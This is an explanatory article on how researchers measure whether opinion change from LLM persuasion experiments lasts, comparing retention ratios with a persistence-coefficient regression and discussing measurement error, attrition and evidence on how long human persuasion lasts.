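# How Long Opinion Change Lasts After AI Persuasion, and When It Backfires

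## What a persuasion experiment measures

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people think or do. The system is usually a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to write fluent replies. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. In a typical study, a researcher instructs the model to argue for a policy or candidate, a member of the public exchanges typed messages with it for a few minutes, and a survey records that person's opinion before and after. Social scientists have long run similar experiments with leaflets, television advertisements and doorstep canvassers. Unlike a leaflet, an LLM can answer each reader's objections, and it can hold far more conversations at once than a canvasser can.

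Most of these experiments find that opinions shift the same day, often by about ten points on a 0 to 100 scale. It is much less clear how much of that shift remains weeks or months later, and whether some people, or most people on some issues, keep their original opinion or even move away from the position the AI argued for, which researchers call backfire.

Much of the interest in both questions comes from elections. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk with an AI model that advocated one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. The conversations shifted candidate preferences more than video advertisements typically do. However, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them,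 and Nature Asia (2025), in its summary of the research, cautions that the effects may not carry over to real political settings. A shift three weeks before polling day can change a result only if enough of it remains when people vote. Persistence matters even more for opinions on policy, which have no polling day, because a shift that fades within a month leaves opinion where it began unless the conversations continue.

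An average can hide backfire. If a conversation moves a group an average of 4 points towards a carbon tax, everyone may have moved 4 points, or three quarters of the group may have moved 8 points towards the tax and the rest 8 points against it. Before contacting a million people, a campaign would want to know which had happened, and so would anyone worried about political division.

### One experiment, step by step

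Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 LLMs and 707 political issues. Their procedure is close to standard, so this section follows one participant through it.

A participant signs up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. She passes a short writing test, reads a consent form that mentions a possible conversation with an AI model, and gives her age and other basic details. The software then picks an issue at random and shows her a position on it, such as "The government should raise taxes on air travel." She answers three questions about that position on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average of her answers is her first rating. She also writes a few sentences to explain her view.

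The software then randomly assigns her to a group that has a persuasive conversation or to a control group that does not. In the persuasion group, an LLM instructed to persuade her starts a text conversation of two to ten turns. She can stop after the second turn and still be paid, but most people continued longer, and the conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Immediately afterwards, she answers the same three questions again, explains any change, rates the conversation, and reads a debrief about the purpose of the study.

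The immediate effect is the difference between the two groups in the average second rating:

immediate effect = mean second rating (persuasion group) − mean second rating (control group)

If the persuasion group ends at 60 and the control group at 51, the effect is 9 percentage points (pp), where one point means one step on the 0 to 100 scale. In practice researchers usually fit a regression that also takes account of the first rating:

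second rating = a + b × group + c × first rating + error

Here "group" equals 1 for people in the persuasion group and 0 for people in the control group, and b is the immediate effect. Including the first rating makes the estimate of b more precise. People who start at 80 tend to finish high in either group, and adjusting for this makes smaller effects detectable.

Random assignment allows a causal reading of b. People who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot probably differ from people who don't, for example in how much politics interests them. Random assignment spreads such differences over both groups, and in large groups they nearly balance. Dropout can upset that balance. Between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of participants in these experiments left after assignment but before the second rating, and there was some evidence that dropout differed across conditions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues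 therefore repeated their analysis, treating everyone who left as someone whose opinion had not changed, and their main results held.

### Measurement error and the need for a control group

A person who mildly favours taxes on air travel might answer 62 one day and 57 the next without having changed her mind. Nobody's view on these taxes is exact to one point in a hundred, so she puts the slider somewhere within a wide range that fits her view. Her mood or the question she answered just before may affect where she puts it. Variation that reflects no change in what a person thinks is called measurement error.

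A rough idea of its size comes from *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on whether people resist a chatbot more when they learn that it intends to persuade them. It too used three sliders from 0 to 100. Their reliability, a figure between 0 and 1 that reflects how closely the answers to the three questions go together, was .90 before the conversation, and the standard deviation of the ratings (their typical distance from the average) was 25.7 points. A textbook formula turns these two numbers into a typical error for one person's rating:

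typical error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability) = 25.7 × √0.10 ≈ 8 points

The drop from 62 to 57 is therefore well within the measurement error, even on a fairly good scale. A change score contains the error of both ratings, so its typical error for an individual is about 11 points. The true figure may be higher, because a passing mood that affects all three answers on the same day does not lower this kind of reliability.

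Measurement errors matter less for group averages, because errors that raise some people's scores and lower others' mostly cancel. Across 1,000 people, the 11-point error shrinks to about a third of a point. An experiment can therefore detect an average shift of 2 or 3 pp but cannot necessarily show whether any particular participant changed her mind.

Averaging cannot remove drift, which is change that runs in the same direction for many people and has nothing to do with the persuasion. A news story may break between the two ratings. People may think harder about a question the second time they see it, or after they have had to write down their reasons. Drift can also be purely statistical. Suppose a researcher looks only at people whose first rating was below 50. Some of them usually rate below 50, while others happened to place the slider lower than usual that day. On the second rating,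 the latter tend to move back up, so the group's average rises even if nobody has tried to persuade them. Without a control group, this rise would look like successful persuasion of opponents. Control participants who started below 50 show the same rise, so subtracting their average change removes it.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a small study in which a chatbot tried to shift people's moral judgments, found modest drift in its control condition, where the chatbot made no such attempt. The study used an index of proportional change, which was positive when judgments moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. In the control condition, the index was −0.020 right after the conversation and 0.030 two weeks later. In the persuasion condition, it was 0.087 and then 0.158. Subtracting the control value from the persuasion value at two weeks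 leaves about 0.13 that can be attributed to the chatbot's persuasion.

Many researchers now use an active control, in which control participants have a chat of similar length on a neutral topic. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the control group talked with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which compared the influence of several LLMs with that of organised public deliberation, assigned a quarter of its participants to talk about travel. Half of its twelve topics concerned relations between people and chatbots, and ten minutes with a chatbot might well change someone's view of chatbots whatever the subject. An active control exposes both groups to that influence, so it drops out of the difference between them.

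Even with this design, some of the immediate effect might be politeness, because people who have just read arguments for a tax can guess which answer the researchers hope for, unlike people who have been chatting about holidays. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that politeness or inattention is a poor explanation for effects that are still there months later. This seems right, and it means that surveying people again helps check whether the first result was real, which is useful even to researchers with no interest in elections.

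### Attitudes, beliefs, intentions and behaviour

The experiments described so far mostly measure attitudes, which are evaluations of a policy, a candidate or a group. Researchers measure factual beliefs differently, because a belief can be correct or incorrect, whereas no fact settles whether an attitude rating of 62 is correct. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, participants who held a misconception about economics had three rounds of conversation with ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to persuade them of the view that academic economists share. Participants then answered the original question again, and the researchers recorded whether they had switched to the consensus statement or, if not, where they stood on an ordinal scale. New evidence bears more directly on a belief like that than on an attitude, because its relevance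 to an attitude depends on what the person cares about.

A person's intention, meaning what she says she will do, such as how likely she is to vote and for whom, can differ widely from her behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments designed around this gap. LLMs urged 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if, after the conversation, they said they wished to sign, went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive messages from the organisation and pressed the button. In the second experiment, the share of people who signed was 19.7 percentage points higher after a persuasive conversation than after a neutral one.

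The same experiments also recorded attitudes towards the petitions, and the effects on support had little relation to the effects on signing. The correlation between the two was 0.05 across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment; neither was distinguishable from zero. Supplying facts about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing attitudes and the least effective for gaining signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

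The result rules out the assumption that whatever moves the slider most will also move people to act most. It does not show that attitudes and behaviour are unrelated, because fifteen and eight data points are few for estimating a correlation, and the strategies differed so little in their effect on signing that any relationship would be hard to see. Nearly all earlier research on AI persuasion measured attitudes, so its findings about whether effects last or fade do not by themselves settle what happens to behaviour.

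### Static messages and conversations

Early studies of LLM persuasion mostly used static messages, which the model writes and the participant reads without being able to reply. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people, in which reading such messages shifted views even on polarised policies such as an assault weapons ban.

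Conversation does better, at least in the largest test. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message and others talk with the model that had written it. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the message moved people by 6.1 pp relative to the control group, and the conversation beat the message by a further 2.94 pp. With GPT-4.5, from early 2025, the message moved people by 6.9 pp and the conversation beat it by 3.60 pp. That is roughly half as much again in both cases. (The paper gives the first gain as 41 percent, though 2.94 divided by 6.1 is 48 percent; perhaps the two figures come from separate regressions.)

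Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a different conclusion. In two studies on controversial US issues, messages that drew people into an interaction were not clearly more persuasive than a single generic message. Their studies were much smaller, and an advantage of 3 percentage points is easy to miss in a small sample, so the two results may well be compatible.

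It is less certain that the back-and-forth itself explains the advantage, because nine minutes of conversation contain far more argument than 200 words do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues slowed an AI persuader to the typing speed of human debaters and limited its messages to about 55 words, instead of nearly 300. The conversations had about as many turns as before, but the number of checkable claims in each fell from about 37 to about 12, and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 percentage points. Much of the advantage of conversation could therefore come from people reading more material. They may not read as much without being paid, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues name as a likely limit on what such systems could achieve outside a survey.

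## How persistence is calculated, and how the methods can disagree

To measure how much of a shift lasts, researchers ask the same people the same questions again some weeks later. Each participant then has three ratings: t0 from before the conversation, t1 from just after it, and t2 from the later survey, called the recontact. Researchers have two common ways to turn these ratings into a statement such as "a third of the effect was still there after a month". The two methods use different information and can give very different answers for the same people.

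### Comparing the groups again

The recontact effect is calculated like the immediate effect, but with the third rating:

recontact effect = mean t2 (persuasion group) − mean t2 (control group)

Retention expresses it as a share of the immediate effect:

retention = recontact effect ÷ immediate effect

In an invented example, the persuasion group averages 50 before the conversation, 60 just after it and 54 a month later. The control group averages 50, 50 and 51 at the same points. The immediate effect is 10 pp, the recontact effect is 3 pp, and retention is 30 percent.

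Without the control group, calculated retention would be 40 percent, because the persuasion group was still 4 points above its starting level, but 1 of those points is drift. If the control group had instead fallen to 49, retention would be 50 percent, but the calculation without it would still give 40. Opinions can drift far more in a month than during a nine-minute conversation, so the control group matters more at recontact than on the day of the conversation.

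Retention includes any difference the conversation causes between the groups, even one that appears only later (a sleeper effect). Some researchers want to exclude these late effects and measure only how much of the original shift lasts.

### The persistence coefficient

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues took this narrower view in their follow-up to the US election experiment. The supplement to *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* sets out their method, a regression of each person's change at recontact on that person's immediate change:

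t2 − t0 = a + b × (t1 − t0) + c × t0 + error

The slope b is the persistence coefficient. It would be 1 if everyone kept all of their immediate change, and 0 if the change at recontact were unrelated to the immediate change. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues therefore read b as the share of the original change that persists. For candidate preference, b was 0.34, which they describe as "slightly more than a third".

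Their main argument for the method is statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. An effect that has shrunk to a third of its size is much harder to distinguish from zero, and losing participants before the follow-up makes it harder still. Participants whose opinions did not change initially also add noise to a comparison of groups, since they have no change that could persist.

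To show the gain in power, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues simulated 400 settings, with 1,000 artificial data sets for each. The settings differed in sample size (500 to 2,000 people), in the size and variability of the immediate effect, and in how much of it persisted. Each simulated person had a first rating, a second rating that added a persuasive effect, and a third rating that kept part of that effect and added some noise. Comparing the groups at recontact found a statistically significant effect in 41 percent of the settings, while the regression found a significant slope in 85 percent. The regression's average slope matched the true persistence every time.

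However, the immediate effect was significant in only 83 percent of the settings in the same simulations, so the method detected what remained of the effect slightly more often than researchers could detect the effect when it was fresh. The method must therefore be using something other than the difference between the groups, and in fact the regression has no term for group. It uses differences between individuals in how far their ratings moved, and ratings also move for reasons other than persuasion.

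### What measurement error does to the slope

A participant's view of a candidate might stay at 60 throughout, while her slider answers are 54 at first, then 61, and 59 a month later. Her immediate change is +7 and her change at recontact is +5, so most of the AI's effect seems to have lasted, even though her view never changed. Both changes are measured from her first answer (t0), which was too low, so the same error inflates both and makes them more alike.

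Lin, Czarnek and colleagues were aware of a problem of this kind. They added t0 to the right-hand side of the regression, which they had not planned to do, to make sure that the relationship was not "a statistical artifact". This removes only a small part of the problem, as a short calculation that is not in their supplement shows.

Suppose nobody is persuaded. True attitudes have a variance of 1 across people and stay fixed over time. Each rating is the true attitude plus an independent error with variance s². A single rating therefore has variance 1 + s², and any two ratings by the same person have covariance 1 because they share only the true attitude.

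Since t0 stands on both sides of the regression, moving it to the right changes its own coefficient and leaves b alone. So b is simply the weight on t1 when t1 and t0 together predict t2. The two earlier ratings are equally good guides to the third, so they receive equal weights, and the least-squares condition for those weights is:

b × (1 + s²) + b × 1 = 1

which gives

b = 1 ÷ (2 + s²)

With s² = 0.25, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.80, the slope is 0.44. The usual reading would be that 44 percent of the persuasion had lasted, even though the data contain no persuasion. A more reliable scale raises the slope slightly, to 0.47 at a reliability of 0.90, and the slope approaches one half as the errors shrink further. (With no error and no persuasion, t1 − t0 is zero for everyone, so the slope can't be calculated.) Without t0 on the right-hand side, the slope is exactly one half for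 any amount of error.

The simulations could not reveal this because they put no measurement error in the first two ratings, t0 and t1. The second rating was the first plus the persuasive effect. Only the third rating had added noise, and noise in the outcome alone makes a slope less precise without biasing it.

Real experiments presumably contain both persuasion and error. Let the persuasive effect vary between people with variance v, independently of their initial attitudes, and let a share β of it last until recontact. The same algebra then gives a weighted average:

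b = w × β + (1 − w) × 1 ÷ (2 + s²)

w = v(1 + s²) ÷ [v(1 + s²) + s²(2 + s²)]

The weight w on true persistence depends on how much of the movement in the ratings comes from persuasion. Suppose true attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points, persuasive effects have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, and reliability is again 0.80. Then w is one sixth, and the slope is 0.37 if the persuasion vanishes completely and 0.54 if all of it lasts. A researcher who found a slope of 0.4 would learn very little about whether the persuasion had vanished or lasted.

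Lin, Czarnek and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is correlational, and argue that a confounder is unlikely because it would have to change t1 and t2 but not t0, when only about eight minutes separate t0 from t1. This is a fair answer to the concern that an outside event changed people's opinions. But an error in t0 alone produces the same pattern, even if nothing happens in those eight minutes.

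They also fitted a mediation model, which multiplies the immediate effect of the conversation by the slope from t1 to t2. For candidate preference, the product was 0.82 points and clearly different from zero. This is less independent support than it seems, because the model uses the same slope as the earlier estimate. Even if the effect had disappeared by recontact, measurement error would still make the slope positive, so multiplying it by a positive immediate effect would give a positive product.

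The slope can also be too low. Suppose half of the persuaded people move 2 points and keep both, while the other half move 10 points and keep 2. The average change falls from 6 points to 2, so a third of the effect remains. But with an equally large control group that does not move, the slope is only 0.18, even with perfect measurement, because regression gives more weight to people who moved further.

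Instrumental variables estimation keeps the regression but uses only the part of each person's immediate change that random assignment explains. With two groups, the estimate is the difference between the groups at recontact divided by the difference just after the conversation. This is the same as retention, and it loses the original regression's extra statistical power. Most of that regression's power therefore came from immediate change that random assignment does not explain.

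### The two methods on the same data

In the supplement, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues also compared the groups at recontact, an analysis they label post hoc because they had not planned it. The US experiment had no neutral control group, so they compared people who talked with the pro-Harris AI to those who talked with the pro-Trump AI.

| Outcome | Persistence coefficient | Recontact effect as a share of the immediate effect |
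|---|---|---|
| Candidate preference | 0.34 | 26% |
| Likelihood of voting, Harris supporters | 0.39 | 42% |
| Likelihood of voting, Trump supporters | 0.44 | 36% |
| Stated vote for Harris | 0.50 | about 97% |
| Stated vote for Trump | 0.63 | about 0% |

The supplement gives the percentages in the top three rows. The other two are its estimates at recontact (2.97 and 0.04 percentage points in the share of people who would vote for the candidate) divided by its estimates from just after the conversation (3.06 and 2.22). Both are approximate because the recontact estimates cover only people who returned.

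In the top three rows the methods roughly agree, which Lin, Czarnek and colleagues take as support for their approach. None of those three recontact effects differs significantly from zero, which they attribute to lower statistical power. That is plausible, but estimates too imprecise to exclude zero are also weak evidence for a slope of 0.34. The last two rows are harder to reconcile. The coefficient is higher for the Trump vote than for the Harris vote, yet at recontact the difference between the groups was nearly as large as before for Harris and had disappeared for Trump. Neither percentage is very reliable by itself, since the confidence intervals for those differences run from 0.44 to 5.50 points for Harris and from −2.55 to 2.64 for Trump. Still, the Harris result is the best direct evidence in the study that an effect lasted (p = .022, or q = .050 after correcting for the number of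 tests).

The slope of 0.34 is compatible with no persistence at all, and also with persistence of about a third. In the simple model above, measurement error alone gives a slope of 0.44 to 0.47 on a reasonably good scale. The observed slope is an average of that value and true persistence, so true persistence would have to be below 0.34. But the model assumes that errors are independent. If a passing mood affects t0 and t1, which are minutes apart, and has gone by t2, error alone gives a lower slope. A mood with a variance of 0.3 lowers it from 0.44 to 0.35, close to the observed 0.34.

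The slopes without t0 on the right-hand side point the same way. For the last four outcomes in the table they are 0.55, 0.56, 0.54 and 0.67, mostly close to the one half that pure error produces. (For candidate preference the supplement gives 0.72, with an interval of 0.43 to 1.16. The same three numbers appear in its mediation analysis, so this is probably a copying slip.)

The journal published the referees' reports under the manuscript's earlier title, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. None of the referees questioned the coefficient, and one repeated the 34 percent figure as the share of the effect that survived. In a signed joint review, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu wrote that the simulation-based modelling was more advanced than they were comfortable fully evaluating, and suggested that a specialist check it. The reply to that comment mentions an updated code repository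 but does not mention a specialist.

The other large study with a follow-up, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, seems to have compared groups. It measures persuasion as a difference between groups unless stated otherwise, and it reports that 36 percent of the immediate effect in one set of conversations, and 42 percent in another, was still evident after a month. This wording fits retention, though the passage with these figures does not give the formula. If the figures do measure retention, the 36 percent and the 0.34 from the US election experiment are different quantities, and their similarity is not evidence that the two studies agree.

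### Uncertainty in a ratio

Retention has a weakness of its own, which is that it divides one uncertain number by another. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is approximately:

SE(retention) ≈ √(SE_R² + r² × SE_I² − 2r × Cov) ÷ I

Here I is the immediate effect, r is retention, SE_R and SE_I are the standard errors of the recontact and immediate effects, and Cov is the covariance of the two estimates. The covariance is usually positive because both estimates come from the same people.

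In the example with effects of 10 and 3 pp, if the standard errors are 1 and 1.2 points and the estimates correlate at 0.5, the 95 percent confidence interval for retention runs from about 9 to 51 percent. If the effects were instead 3 and 0.9 pp, with the same standard errors and correlation, retention would still be 30 percent, but the interval would run from about −41 to 101 percent. Dividing by a small immediate effect magnifies any error in the numerator, so studies that shift people only slightly can provide almost no information about the share that lasts. The formula for the interval also becomes unreliable when the immediate effect is close to zero. Researchers can instead resample their participants many times and recalculate the ratio for each sample (a bootstrap), but no method produces a narrow interval when the denominator might be zero.

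For this reason, it helps to report the recontact effect in points as well as the percentage. An estimate of three points, give or take two, is useful even when the percentage is too uncertain to interpret.

Another bias arises when researchers follow up only the conditions that worked best. The largest of several immediate effects is usually large partly by luck. If the luck came from how participants happened to answer that day, it does not repeat at recontact. The immediate effect, which is the denominator, is then too big, and the persuasion appears to fade faster than it did.

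The immediate effect in the denominator must also be calculated from only the people who returned. Suppose that effect was 10 percentage points among everyone but 12 among those who later came back, perhaps because they had paid more attention. If their effect at recontact is 3.6 points, retention is 30 percent. Dividing by 10 would give 36 percent, and the 6-point difference would be due only to who came back.

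### People who do not come back

Dropout can still distort the retention estimate when both halves of the ratio use the same people. Suppose everyone in the persuasion group rates the policy at 60 just after the conversation, 10 pp above the control group. A month later, half are still at 60 and half have fallen to 48, for an average of 54. Half of those who fell back skip the second survey, maybe because they regret having given in to a chatbot, and those who answer average 56. The control group also loses a quarter of its members, but at random, so dropout doesn't change its average of 51. The recontact effect therefore appears to be 5 pp instead of 3, and retention appears to be 50 percent instead of 30.

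Differential attrition can occur even when both groups lose the same number of people, so equal return rates are reassuring but don't prove its absence. In the US election experiment, 1,936 of 2,306 participants (84 percent) came back, on average 41 days later. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* reports no significant relationship between the assigned conversation and returning, and good balance on most characteristics recorded at the start. These are the right checks, but they cannot show whether people whose opinions had reverted were less willing to return, because the later opinions of those who stayed away are unknown.

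Researchers often correct for dropout by reweighting. They use answers from the first survey to estimate each person's chance of returning, then weight each person who returned by the inverse of that chance. If half of the younger participants return and 80 percent of the older ones do, each younger person counts as 2 people and each older person as 1.25, which restores the original mix of ages. Reweighting works if, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the chance of returning doesn't depend on their opinion at the time of the follow-up, so it helps to include the second rating and the assigned group among those characteristics. Even then, it would not correct for people who didn't return because they regretted a conversation from a month earlier.

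Another option is to count the missing people as unpersuaded, as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did with early dropouts. When Lin, Czarnek and colleagues did this for everyone who failed to return, the coefficient for candidate preference fell from 0.34 to 0.25. They call this very conservative. It is a fairly demanding check on dropout, though not the worst case, because some of the missing people may have moved past their starting point in the other direction. It does not check for measurement error. If 84 percent of people return at random and the rest are counted as unpersuaded, the slope of 0.44 that error alone produced above falls only to 0.37.

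Bounds give the range of effects possible without guessing how the missing people would have answered. The widest bounds assume the most extreme answers. In the invented example, suppose 84 percent of each group return and average 54 in the persuasion group and 51 in the control group. If everyone missing from the persuasion group would have answered 0 and everyone missing from the control group 100, the recontact effect would be −13 pp. The opposite assumption gives +19 pp. Bounds this wide are rarely useful, even though the return rate would be good for most follow-up studies.

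Narrower bounds need an extra assumption, usually that the persuasive conversation doesn't make some people more willing to return and others less willing. Suppose 80 percent of the persuasion group return and 75 percent of the control group. Then one in sixteen of those who returned from the persuasion group would have stayed away after a neutral chat. The researcher can't tell which ones, so they remove the sixteenth with the highest ratings to get a lower bound and the sixteenth with the lowest ratings to get an upper bound. If the return rates are equal, nobody is removed and both bounds equal the ordinary estimate. That estimate would be wrong in the example of the embarrassed participants, where the conversation kept some people away and must have brought others back.

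It is often more informative to calculate how different the missing people would have to be to change the conclusion, so that readers can judge whether such a difference is believable. With 84 percent returning in each group and a recontact effect of 3 pp among them, the effect across everyone is zero only if the conversation moved the people who stayed away by about 16 pp in the opposite direction. If only half had returned, a shift of 3 pp in the opposite direction would be enough.

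## Why persuasion fades, and what makes some of it last

Researchers were measuring how quickly persuasion fades decades before they could test it with chatbots. They have four main explanations for why people return towards their old opinions. Several may be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about whose opinions will stay changed and what a follow-up survey should find.

### Four explanations

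In the 1980s, psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that how long an opinion change lasts depends on how much people think about the message. They called this thinking elaboration, and their theory the elaboration likelihood model. People who elaborate weigh the arguments, raise objections and come up with their own reasons, while people who are tired or uninterested rely on cues such as how trustworthy the source seems. Both groups may change their opinions by the same amount at first. Petty and Cacioppo expected the change to last longer in people who had elaborated, because those people had connected the new opinion to their other beliefs.

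Typing replies to a chatbot would seem to encourage elaboration, and Argyle and colleagues built their experiments partly on that idea. In some conversations, GPT-4 argued directly. In others it used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique in which the interviewer asks people for their own reasons to change instead of supplying them. The interviews often had the weakest effects, though Argyle and colleagues had expected them to persuade most, since people have less to argue against when the reasons are their own. They suggest the theory may need revising. But they measured opinions only just after the exchange, so they did not test its prediction that elaboration makes opinion change last longer. Even if a conversation and a single message each move people 3 points at first, their effects could differ widely a month later.

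John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that on most policies people hold a mixture of considerations for and against, rather than a ready-made opinion, and answer a survey question from the few that come to mind. Suppose someone holds four considerations in favour of a tax on air travel and six against, all equally easy to recall. Her average rating of the tax would be 40 out of 100. A chatbot then gives her two new considerations in favour, and for the rest of the day each is three times as likely to come to mind as any of the old ones. Her average rating rises to 62.5, because the considerations in favour now have a weight of 10 out of 16. A month later, the new considerations are no easier to recall than the others, and her average rating falls to 50 (6 out of 12). More than half of the effect has gone, even though she has forgotten nothing. If she also forgets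 the new considerations, her average rating returns to 40.

Lodge, McGraw and Stroh proposed almost the reverse in *An Impression-Driven Model of Candidate Evaluation* (1989). In their model, people adjust an overall evaluation as each piece of information arrives, then forget the information. A voter may therefore dislike a candidate without remembering why. If this is right, people could forget a conversation with a chatbot and keep the opinion it changed, so something other than forgetting would have to explain the decay.

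*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets from experiments that measured persuasion at least twice, and some of its results support the idea of a running evaluation. Among people who received a message from a credible source, memory of its content fell by 0.70 standard deviations between the first test and the later one, while agreement with it fell by only 0.21. The opinions seem to have outlasted much of the memory of the arguments, though the comparison is rough because the memory figure comes from only 12 data sets and the agreement figure from 47.

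Opinions may also return because people later hear the other side. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman varied the order and spacing of opposing messages in two experiments. Messages received together cancelled each other out. When days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who processed the information more deliberately gave more weight to the earlier one, and their opinions were more stable, which fits Petty and Cacioppo's prediction.

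Opposing messages explain a change in someone's opinion more easily than the loss of a recontact effect, because the control group hears them too. If a newspaper campaign lowers support by 4 points in both groups, the effect is unchanged. The campaign reduces the effect only if it moves the persuaded people more than the control group. That could easily happen if, for instance, the campaign answers the chatbot's arguments, or if most of the control group already opposed the policy and had little room to move. An issue that people hear about constantly should therefore show more decay than an obscure one only if the new arguments work better on the people the chatbot persuaded.

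A study could separate these explanations by reminding a random half of the returning participants of the chatbot's main arguments just before they rate the policy again. If the arguments had only become harder to recall, the reminder should restore much of the lost effect. It should add little if people had already absorbed the arguments into an overall evaluation. Half of the control group would need to read the same arguments, since a reminder can itself persuade people. Follow-ups of AI conversations have so far used simpler tests, such as measuring what people remember and how closely they follow the news (see the next section).

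### How long human persuasion lasts

The effect of campaign advertising fades quickly. In 2006, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues worked with Texas governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign to randomize when television advertising began in each participating media market and how heavily it ran. The experiment covered about $2 million of television and radio advertising, while pollsters interviewed about 1,000 registered voters a day. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011) reports a strong effect on voting preferences, most of which had disappeared a week later. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues concluded that the advertisements had mainly made some considerations temporarily easier to recall. If voters had instead used the advertisements to update a running evaluation of the candidates, more of the effect should have lasted.

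Hill, Lo, Zaller and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, found a more mixed pattern in data from the 2000 presidential election and the 2006 state and congressional elections. Most of the effect of advertising again faded quickly, but in the presidential race some of it lasted at least six weeks. In the state and congressional races, the effect was larger at first but faded faster and more completely. They concluded that part of the effect depended on what people could recall and part reflected a more lasting evaluation of the candidates. Because their data came from ordinary campaigns, they had to rely on statistics to rule out other differences between places with heavy and light advertising.

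The effects of newspaper opinion pieces last longer. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) randomly assigned people in two samples, one of online workers and one of elites, to read one of five pieces or none, and surveyed them again over the following month. The pieces moved opinions by about half a point on a seven-point scale, or about 8 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and a clear effect remained after a month.

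Someone who reads an opinion piece follows an argument for several minutes, while a television advertisement lasts perhaps thirty seconds and interrupts something else. The difference in durability is therefore what Petty and Cacioppo would expect, but it is not strong evidence for their theory, because the studies also differed in other ways. The advertisements ran during an election campaign, when rivals could reply, and researchers measured their effect across everyone in a media market, including people who never saw them. The readers of the opinion pieces were survey participants, many of whom may have heard nothing more about the subject.

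The longest-lasting effects come from doorstep conversations. In *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) studied 56 canvassers who talked with 501 voters in Miami for about ten minutes each. Some voters talked about transgender people and were asked to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. The control group talked about recycling. The conversations about transgender people reduced prejudice for at least three months. They also increased support for a law against discrimination, even after voters were shown arguments against it. Chong and Druckman would expect such competing arguments to weaken an earlier effect.

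In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), Kalla and Broockman tested which part of such conversations matters. In three experiments, 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people, subjects on which many people feel moral conviction. In the first experiment, canvassers who only gave arguments had no effect. Canvassers who also exchanged personal stories with voters, without judging what they heard, produced an effect that lasted for at least four months. This counts against the view that people retain good arguments above all else. The lasting effect was small, at 0.08 standard deviations, or 2 points on a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25.

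Comparisons between canvassers and chatbots also need care because the timing of the first measurement can differ. In Miami, the first follow-up survey came three days after the visit, so it missed any change that had already faded. AI experiments usually take their first measurement within minutes. Suppose a chatbot moves people by 10 points at once, and 5 points remain after three days and 4 after three months. Retention is 40 percent measured from the end of the conversation, but 80 percent measured from the third day. The canvassing effects may therefore look more durable than they would if canvassers had surveyed people at the door.

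Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring human persuaders in the same way as AI. When they recontacted participants in September 2026, the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 pp and the AI's from 12.9 to 1.9 pp, in the studies for which they report these figures. Based on the point estimates, the humans retained about 5 percent of their effect and the AI about 15 percent (14 in the paper). But the confidence interval for the humans at recontact runs from −1.1 to 1.9 pp, so they may have retained as much as a quarter. In another of the studies, professional canvassers and the AI both asked people to donate to Save the Children. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Human contact alone is evidently not enough to make persuasion last, at least when people type to each other.

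### The sleeper effect

During the Second World War, Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield studied how the US Army's *Why We Fight* films influenced soldiers, surveying men either five days or nine weeks after a showing. *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949) reports that the difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who had not was larger after nine weeks than after five days, which the researchers called a sleeper effect.

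They suggested that soldiers at first discounted the film because it was army propaganda, then forgot the source but remembered the information. Psychologists call a reason to doubt a message, such as an untrustworthy source, a discounting cue. But when Hovland and Walter Weiss tested this explanation in 1951, most people could still name the source at the later survey. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed that people still know who said something but no longer think of the source when the subject comes up.

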